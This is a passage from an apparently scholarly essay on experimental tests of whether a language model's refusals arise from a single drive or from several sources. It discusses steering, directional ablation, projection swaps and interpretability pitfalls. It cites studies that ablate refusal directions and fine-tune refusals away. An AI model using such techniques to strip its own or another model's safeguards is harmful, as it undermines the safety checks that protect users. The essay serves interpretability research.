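A table in which only refusals change also has rank one, since all its other columns are zero. We'd expect this from an output bottleneck, so the test supports a drive or a hub only if at least two kinds of output respond. Even then, it can't distinguish a drive from a hub. Three sources that meet in one variable produce the same table as one source, because the table shows only the narrowest point between inputs and outputs.

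Some of the outputs must not depend on the text of a refusal. Suppose researchers look for spoiler warnings in the model's ordinary replies. When the model refuses to write a review, there is no review to contain a warning. Warnings will then fall as refusals rise, and the two will seem to share a cause even if they are connected only because refusals replace reviews. The discreet tool or task avoids this problem if researchers record the choice before the model starts its reply. A forced choice of a letter also helps, because Epifantsev and colleagues found that models rarely refuse in that form.

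The multiplication rule assumes that responses follow straight lines, but real responses often curve. Refusal probability in Section 2, for example, rises steeply around the threshold and flattens near 1. Suppose one variable takes the values 1, 2 and 3, refusals rise in proportion to it (1, 2, 3), and warnings rise with its square (1, 4, 9). The first two inputs give a determinant of 1 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 2, so the table fails the rank-one check even though a single variable determines both responses.

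Psychologists handle this problem with state-trace analysis, which *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* attributes to Bamber. They plot one output against the other, with a point for each condition. If both outputs can only rise as the hidden variable rises, the points must lie on a curve that never turns down. The example's points, (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), fit such a curve. A fourth condition at (2.5, 3) would not fit, because it has more refusals than the second condition but fewer warnings.

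*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* explains that a departure from the curve means either that there are at least two hidden variables or that the outputs don't always rise with a single hidden variable. The second is a concern with strong steering, which can make a model repeat itself and produce fewer warnings when it should produce more.

State-trace analysis is stricter than the usual comparison of selective effects. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* points out that an effect on one task but not another is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring several variables, and that many well-known dissociations disappear under this method. For instance, a treatment may seem to leave one kind of refusal intact only because that kind was so far above the threshold that a modest reduction made no difference.

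Khindkar and Povarova's result survives this objection. If we plot refusals of harmful requests against refusals of system-prompt questions, ablating one group of features gives the point (55%, 100%), and ablating the other gives (95%, 35%). Between these points one rate rises while the other falls. Unless that order is an artifact of the small samples, no single rising curve fits both points, so at least two variables must lie upstream of refusal. Those variables could be two detectors, so the result is evidence for several inputs but doesn't show that there are several motives.

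A single curve would be weaker evidence than a broken one. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of how Chinese participants recognise faces, describes how several hidden variables can produce one curve if the rules that turn them into outputs depend on one another. It recommends reanalysing the same data with a different factor. In the bookshop, researchers might first compare requests for a hint with requests for the full answer, then requests from contestants with requests from the quizmaster. If both comparisons gave a single curve, the case for one shared variable would be stronger.

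Research on refusal has filled in only part of such a table. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven kinds of input but only two outputs: whether the model refuses and how it words the refusal.

### Give two requests the same projection

If the projection is the only route from a reason to a refusal, then two requests with the same projection should have the same chance of refusal, whatever the reasons. Researchers can set the projection to any value t:

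x′ = x + (t − r̂ᵀx)r̂

Setting t to 0 gives directional ablation. In a swap, researchers set each request's projection to the other request's value and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Suppose the novel request has a projection of 5 and the parcel request has a projection of 3, with the same threshold of 2 as before. The model refuses the first with probability σ(3), or 0.95, and the second with probability σ(1), or 0.73. If refusal depends only on the projection, swapping the projections should exchange these probabilities. But if the parcel request also adds 2 to the push towards refusal by another route, the model refuses both requests with probability 0.95 before the swap. After the swap, the probability falls to 0.73 for the novel request and rises to σ(5), or 0.99, for the parcel request. The reasons for refusal still make a difference, so the projection can't be the only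 route.

Before trusting this result, researchers would swap the component between requests that already have the same projection, which should change nothing. They would also swap it between pairs of novel requests that share the same reason for refusal.

The other outputs best distinguish the arrangements. Under a final common path, the model may still treat novels and parcels differently when it chooses a tool or decides whether to add a warning, even after the two projections are made equal, because each source can have effects that don't pass through the bottleneck. Under a drive or a hub, the push to be discreet should be equally strong for both. The wording of the reply is a poor measure because the model can still read the request and will mention a novel or a parcel under any of these arrangements.

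The instructed refusals of Wang and colleagues would be a good way to check whether the test can detect a second route. They largely survive ablation of the directions for safety refusals, so giving an instructed refusal and a safety refusal the same projection should not make them behave alike. By default, Wang and colleagues ablated only the layers between one third and two thirds of the way through the model, so later layers could have rebuilt some of the signal. For the same reason, researchers doing a swap would need to record the projection at every later layer to make sure it kept the value they set.

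Reblitz-Richardson's interchange patching, described in Section 6, is a related experiment, but he swapped the part of the activations along a set of moral directions and did not compare requests that the model refuses for different reasons.

### Train one category and measure the spread

Training can change the source of a refusal without researchers first having to locate it. They could train the bookshop model to decline a fourth kind of request, such as for crossword solutions, and test whether it also becomes stricter about novels, parcels and quizzes. If one aversion causes all of these refusals, strengthening it for crosswords might make the model stricter about the other requests too, whereas if the refusals have separate sources, the training should be able to affect crosswords alone.

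Results from the opposite kind of training are mixed. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, reduced refusals in one category and measured refusals in seven. These are some of the percentages for Mistral 7B:

| Category | Original model | After training on cybersecurity | After training on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
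| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 |

The cybersecurity training reduced refusals about safety but hardly affected the other categories. This is hard to explain if all the refusals came from a single source that the training weakened. The safety training had much wider effects, and it reduced refusals about cybersecurity proportionally more than refusals about safety. In Qwen 2.5 7B, cybersecurity training again had mostly local effects and safety training had wide ones.

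But a widespread change doesn't establish a shared motive. "Safety" was a broad category, drawn from several general collections of unsafe requests, so the training may have covered more kinds of refusal. It may also have altered the shared control point. After the safety training, Qwen's refusals of prompts meant to reveal excessive caution fell from 51.5% to 10.5%, which suggests the model had become less likely to refuse in general. A local change wouldn't rule out a shared motive either, because training might have cut the link from one detector to a single goal.

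Mushtaq and colleagues also found that cybersecurity training mainly affected the category whose layer 5 activations were most similar to those for cybersecurity, while the safety representation overlapped with nearly all the others. These results fit shared recognition at least as well as they fit a shared drive.

The effects of training on one task can spread to another even when neither task involves anything like a motive. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of five symbols. The network had to work out from four examples whether to copy the first or last symbol, then apply the same rule to a new string. Some networks saw both tasks equally often from the start. For others, one task made up 90% of the early training, and the proportions gradually became equal.

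The researchers then trained the networks to output a special refusal symbol for one of the tasks. In networks that had learned one task before the other, refusal stayed mostly within the chosen task. In networks with balanced training, it spilled over to the other task, particularly early in refusal training. These networks refused too much because both tasks used the same pathway, not because they had developed an aversion to copying.

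In the bookshop example, researchers would need to measure more than refusals. If training on crosswords also made the model add spoiler warnings to its reviews, a change to a drive would be the better explanation. If it made the model decline more kinds of request but didn't affect its reviews or tool choices, the training probably changed something that controls only refusal. Researchers should repeat these measurements throughout training, because the spillover in Bruijns and colleagues' networks was partly temporary.

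### Try the tests on models with known goals

Nobody knows how often these tests would give the right answer. To find out, researchers could train small models, each with one of the four arrangements, and have a second team run the tests without knowing which model has which arrangement.

To give a model a single drive, training might apply one penalty for spoiling any surprise, whether in a reply, through a tool or in its choice of task. To give a model a shared bottleneck instead, training might teach three separate rules about novels, parcels and quizzes that affect only refusals. The models should refuse the same requests, so that the second team can't tell which is which from refusal rates alone.

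The error rates would show how strongly each result favors one explanation over the other. Suppose the effects of training on one category spread widely in 90% of models with a unitary drive but also in 60% of those with a final common path. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely and then saw wide spread should raise the probability of a drive only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

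Verifying that the models have the intended arrangement is difficult. A model may learn several motives from one objective, or one motive from several objectives (Section 2). The course of training can also matter a lot. Bruijns and colleagues compared networks that had learned the same two tasks, including only those that did both well. In the networks that learned one task before the other, disabling the second layer's attention reduced accuracy on copying the first symbol to about 2% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99%. In the balanced networks, the same intervention roughly halved accuracy on both tasks, to 52% and 43%.

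Researchers would have to inspect each small model's internals to confirm its structure, or build the causal models of Section 2 directly into a network's weights. They would also need to train many networks, since only 22 of the 100 balanced ones became accurate at both tasks on new strings, compared with all 100 of those that learned one task first.

These networks are a useful start on the seventh test, because they provide both shared and separate pathways with the same visible behaviour. However, they have neither one goal nor several, because copying symbols is a task and not something a network could pursue by different means. A full validation would need models that make choices and trade-offs as well as refusals. A test that worked on those models might still fail on a large chat model, but one that failed on a small model with a known goal would be hard to trust on a large one.

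### What each arrangement predicts

The table below assumes that the refusal direction carries the shared variable itself. For the training test, it also assumes that the training changes a source, not a detector or the shared control point. "Other behaviour" means warnings, tool calls and task choices. The test on small models has no row because it checks the other six tests.

| Test | Unitary drive | Common evaluative hub | Single-source response control | Final common path |
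|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one source, with recognition intact | All refusals weaken, and so does other behaviour | Refusals and other behaviour weaken for one concern only | All refusals weaken, but other behaviour stays the same | Refusals weaken for one concern only, along with any separate effects of that source |
| Add the direction and offer other means | Refusals and other behaviour change | Refusals and other behaviour change | Only refusals change | Only refusals change |
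| Add the direction and attach a cost | The model gives up more, whether by declining or by choosing a worse-paid task | The model gives up more, whether by declining or by choosing a worse-paid task | The model gives up more only by declining | The model gives up more only by declining |
| Cross inputs with outputs | One rising curve fits refusals and other behaviour | One rising curve fits refusals and other behaviour | Other behaviour does not follow refusals | Other behaviour follows the separate sources, if it changes at all |
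| Give two requests the same projection | The reason no longer affects refusals or other behaviour | The reason no longer affects refusals or other behaviour, unless a source has its own route | The reason no longer affects refusals, and other behaviour stays as it was | The reason no longer affects refusals but may still affect other behaviour |
| Train one category | The change spreads to all refusals and to other behaviour | The change stays mostly within one concern but includes other behaviour | The change spreads to all refusals but not to other behaviour | The change stays mostly within one concern's refusals |

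## What could make these experiments mislead?

The predictions in Section 7 assume that researchers change the variable they mean to change and that the rest of the model keeps working normally. If either assumption fails, the failure may not be visible in the model's reply. For example, a steered bookshop model might use ordinary words to decline to reveal a novel's ending, but produce that refusal through a mechanism it never uses when it declines without steering.

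### Steering far outside the normal range

Activation addition can produce activations that no prompt would. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether successful steering recreates a state the model would reach without steering.

They first tested an edit that did change the state the model computes from. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one, then altered one hidden part of the state without changing the written text. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits elsewhere in the activation. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed with it, so the edit was not just pushing the model towards one answer.

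Ordinary steering gave different results. The researchers gave a Qwen model examples of turning verbs into the past tense and a Llama model examples of translating English into Spanish. They scrambled the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", and tried to restore the right answers by adding a steering vector at one layer. For comparison, they copied in the unscrambled prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. The table gives each effect as a share of the gain from copying.

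| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Same vector, shortened to a natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the unscrambled prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

At the strength at which steering worked, the vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the scrambled and unscrambled activations. So the steering did not work by putting the model into the state it normally reaches at that layer.

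In Llama, equally long vectors in other directions had little effect or made the answers worse. In Qwen, three of the four alternatives worked slightly better than the real vector, at 61% to 67%. The fourth, a random vector, reached only 18%. A researcher who had used only the random vector as a control would have thought the steering much more specific than it was.

Shih and colleagues picked one strongly steerable task and layer for each model and did not study refusal, where the pushes are much smaller. Arditi and colleagues added the difference between harmful and harmless requests at its natural length. In Gemma 2 9B, Khindkar and Povarova measured that difference as about 146 units at layer 20, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports steering at the same layer with a strength of 100. The two studies used different prompts, but a push of that size is far less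 than 77 times the natural difference.

An intervention can push an activation outside the normal range even if every value it uses comes from a real activation. Suppose the activations for one kind of request fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with almost any shape. The projection swap in Section 7 has the same problem, because it combines one request's projection with the rest of another's activation.

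Grant and colleagues add that whether an unnatural activation is a problem depends on the claim. A direction can still control refusal through unnatural activations, but such activations weaken the case that the model normally refuses this way.

A good check is to repeat any steering experiment with an addition the size of the natural gap in activations between harmful and harmless requests. In the tests of choices and costs, researchers would report the smallest addition that changes each behaviour, as a share of that gap. They would also add directions of the same length that represent other subjects or styles, since Qwen's results show that random directions are too weak a comparison.

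### Waking an idle pathway

Intervening on a direction can also change the model's behavior by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 4 for a request for private data and 0 for a harmless request, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both requests, but later layers would refuse if it rose. The model normally refuses the private-data request by some other route. Now take the direction halfway between the two entries, v = (0.71, 0.71). The private-data request, (4, 0), has a projection of 2.83 onto v, and the harmless one, (0, 0), has a projection of 0. If we give the harmless request the other's projection, its activation becomes

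(0, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2)

The second entry has risen to 2, which pushes the model towards refusing. Ablating v from the private-data request gives

(4, 0) − 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, −2)

and this pushes the model towards complying. So v can pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency, although the model never uses it to refuse. Neither entry would pass by itself, because the first affects nothing and the second doesn't differ between the requests.

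Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. When an unfinished sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and John then handed something over, the model can name Mary as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction inside a feed-forward block to make the model favour the wrong name, and it weakened the preference for the right one by 46.7%. The effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that has no route to the model's output, although removing that part should have made no difference. Replacing the block's whole activation did not weaken the preference at all.

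A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check, with its effect falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name. The residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier components contribute at a token passes through it. The refusal direction is also in the residual stream, so this is reassuring.

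In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the word "illusion" and the check. They return to a toy network from the original paper, in which one unit plainly carries the signal, and show that even this unit fails the check, keeping only 20% of its effect when they remove the disconnected part. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the directions found inside feed-forward blocks changed the model's chosen name at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in preference matters more than how often the name changes, because several components usually contribute to the same task and three with an effect this size would change the answer.

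Wu and colleagues seem right that failing the check doesn't prove that a direction is inactive. They regard directions that really are inactive as interesting evidence of a network's latent structure, which is reasonable if we want to know what a network could do. But a pathway that is normally inactive can't explain how a chat model normally refuses.

Known cases were lacking, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they optimised directions for their effect on the answer. When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes came mainly through those pathways. Two common measures of how far an altered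 activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting such cases on this task.

Differences in means did much better. In the unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful interventions using them relied heavily on later activity outside its normal range. This agrees with the two-entry example, where the difference in means, (4, 0), has no effect, so Arditi and colleagues' selection would have rejected it. But Wollschläger and colleagues found their cones by optimisation, so some of the directions in them may work through pathways not involved in normal refusals.

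Researchers can check for this by holding later neurons within the range they show during natural refusals and measuring how much of the steering effect disappears. Liu and Chen developed the method on questions of grammar, not refusal. It caught at least 80% of the cases in which planted pathways took individual units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. If little of the steering effect disappears, a hidden pathway of the first kind is therefore less likely, but the test would probably have missed one of the second kind.

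### Backup features

An ablation can make a real source look unnecessary if another part of the model takes over. Suppose a danger source adds 4 to the projection z, and a backup adds 3 only when the danger source is inactive. By the formula in Section 2, ablating the source would lower the refusal probability from 0.88 to 0.12 without the backup, but only to 0.73 with it. A researcher who saw the smaller drop might conclude that the source hardly matters. Prakash and colleagues (2026) reported dormant refusal features of this kind.

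Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with lesions. Animals often recover a skill after brain damage. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues note in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* that this recovery can cast doubt on whether the damaged area was ever directly involved.

Temporary interventions can mislead in the opposite direction. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes rats that Bence Ölveczky's group had trained to press a lever in a certain pattern. An injection that silenced part of the motor cortex left the rats unable to do this, which suggested that the area was necessary. After accidentally damaging one rat's motor cortex, the group decided to compare the injection with permanent lesions. According to The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, temporary and permanent interventions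 can have very different effects, perhaps because suddenly silencing one area also disturbs distant ones.

Ablating a direction is more like the injection, because the model's parameters don't change and any backup must already exist. Training away one category of refusal is more like a lesion with time to recover, because the remaining parameters can change to compensate. A source could therefore look necessary under ablation and unnecessary after training, even if both experiments were sound.

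Researchers can look for backups by recording which later components contribute more to refusal after the ablation, then holding those components at the values they had before it. In the example, this would keep the backup at 0 and lower the refusal probability to 0.12. But holding components fixed can also cause compensation in later components, as Liu and Chen point out. Continued refusal after researchers remove a supposed source is therefore weaker evidence against that source than a selective loss of refusals would be for it.

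### What counts as a refusal?

Researchers have counted refusals by matching stock phrases, training classifiers to detect them, and asking another language model to judge the replies. Results from these methods can differ most for deflections, in which the model avoids answering without saying that it won't.

In Khindkar and Povarova's test with system-prompt questions (Section 5), the phrase matcher recorded a large drop in refusals, but the model judge's labels showed that deflections had replaced most of them. The matcher had counted deflections as refusals before the ablation but evidently missed many afterwards, presumably because their wording had changed.

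This weakens an argument in Section 7, which used the phrase counts to infer that at least two variables lie upstream of refusal. If deflections count as refusals, system-prompt refusals fall only from 100% to 90% by the judge's labels, a difference of two replies out of 20. A single variable would then be much harder to rule out.

The same problem affects warnings. When Khindkar and Povarova ablated the harmful-request features at layer 31, some replies changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to "This is a dangerous request". A matcher that searches for "I cannot" would count these replies as lost refusals. If the model stopped declining but kept warning, that would be evidence for an output bottleneck and against a drive. If it warned the user but still withheld the information, it was refusing in different words.

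A single refusal rate can't separate these cases. Researchers could instead record whether each reply declines, deflects, warns or gives the information, allowing more than one label per reply. They should also have people label a sample of the altered model's replies, because a classifier that works on normal replies may fail once an intervention changes the wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used a trained classifier and compared its labels with human ones, which is better than searching for set phrases. However, a classifier built for safety refusals may still mislabel a reply such as "Which city do you mean?"

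### Would the results hold in other models?

Most tests for separate sources of refusal used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and small sets of prompts. Even models of similar size can differ a lot. When Liu and Chen made their optimiser avoid the main signal for verb agreement, about 30% of the successes in Qwen2.5 7B relied heavily on out-of-range activity, while none did in Pythia 6.9B. Liu and Chen also reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different graphics processor, and some detection scores changed by up to 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

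Results may also differ in larger models. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector controlled choices in a model with 27 billion parameters but had no comparable effect in one with 122 billion. With only two models, we can't tell whether size or model family made the difference. Repeating each test on several sizes of model from one family would separate the effect of size from that of family.

*Beyond a Single Direction* reports that when models reason in writing, the written reasoning carries part of the refusal. Once such a model has written down a concern, every later token can draw on it. If researchers ablate the direction only during the final reply, the model may still refuse because of what it wrote earlier, making the direction look unnecessary. If they ablate it from the start, the reasoning changes too, and they can't tell whether the changed reasoning or the ablation during the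 reply affected the refusal. They would have to vary the two separately, for example by comparing replies with and without the ablation after identical reasoning.

### Is there a fact about how many drives a model has?

Even if every experiment worked perfectly, a critic could say that the number of drives depends on how finely we describe the model. "Avoid harm" sounds like one drive and "avoid injury, humiliation and loss of privacy" sounds like three, but both might describe the same network correctly. In a simple example from Wu and colleagues, the calculation x − x + x just returns x, but we can also see it as copying the input in two different ways.

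The objection is partly right. Suppose researchers measure how strongly two concerns affect three kinds of behaviour:

| | Refusing | Warning | Offering to black out personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With only the first two columns, the determinant from Section 7 is 4 × 2 − 2 × 4 = 0, so a single variable can explain both. With refusing and the third column, it is 4 × 3 − 0 × 4 = 12, so one variable is not enough. Including the third column raises the number of variables needed from one to two, although the model has not changed.

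The best reply is to accept this and decide in advance which interventions and behaviours count. Whether one variable is enough then becomes an empirical question, on which the critic and the defender of a single drive should get the same answer. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that any causal model, even one that predicts a network's behaviour perfectly, is faithful only under the interventions that researchers have performed.

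For the bookshop model, the list might include adding the refusal direction at half and at full natural length, and removing one source at a time. The behaviours might be refusals, spoiler warnings and the choice between the blurb tool and the full-plot tool. The researchers would also state beforehand how they will score replies and what result would count against a single drive. Otherwise they could drop the third column to find one drive, or keep adding finer behaviours until they found several. Zhao and colleagues had some of this freedom in their reply inversion task, because they looked for a wording that separated the two directions in each model.

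Researchers with different goals may reasonably want different lists. Someone who only wants to predict refusals can leave out the choice of tools, but someone who wants to know what the model will do when it can't refuse needs to include it. The two may reach different counts without contradicting each other.

Describing a language model's behaviour as a list of response policies doesn't show that it has no drives. Another critic might say that the model has only learned to decline some requests, add warnings to some answers and prefer some tools, and that "drive" is just a name for the collection. A long enough list of policies could reproduce anything the model has done so far, but it could also reproduce the behaviour of a rat driven by thirst.

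The two views differ in what they predict for new cases. If the policies are separate, we have no reason to expect that changing the variable behind refusals will change an action that training never connected with refusal, such as the choice between two codes in Section 4. If there is a drive, that choice should also shift in the direction that prevents harm. A critic could accept such a shift and still call the whole arrangement a policy, but the policy would include an internal variable that meets Section 1's definition of a drive.
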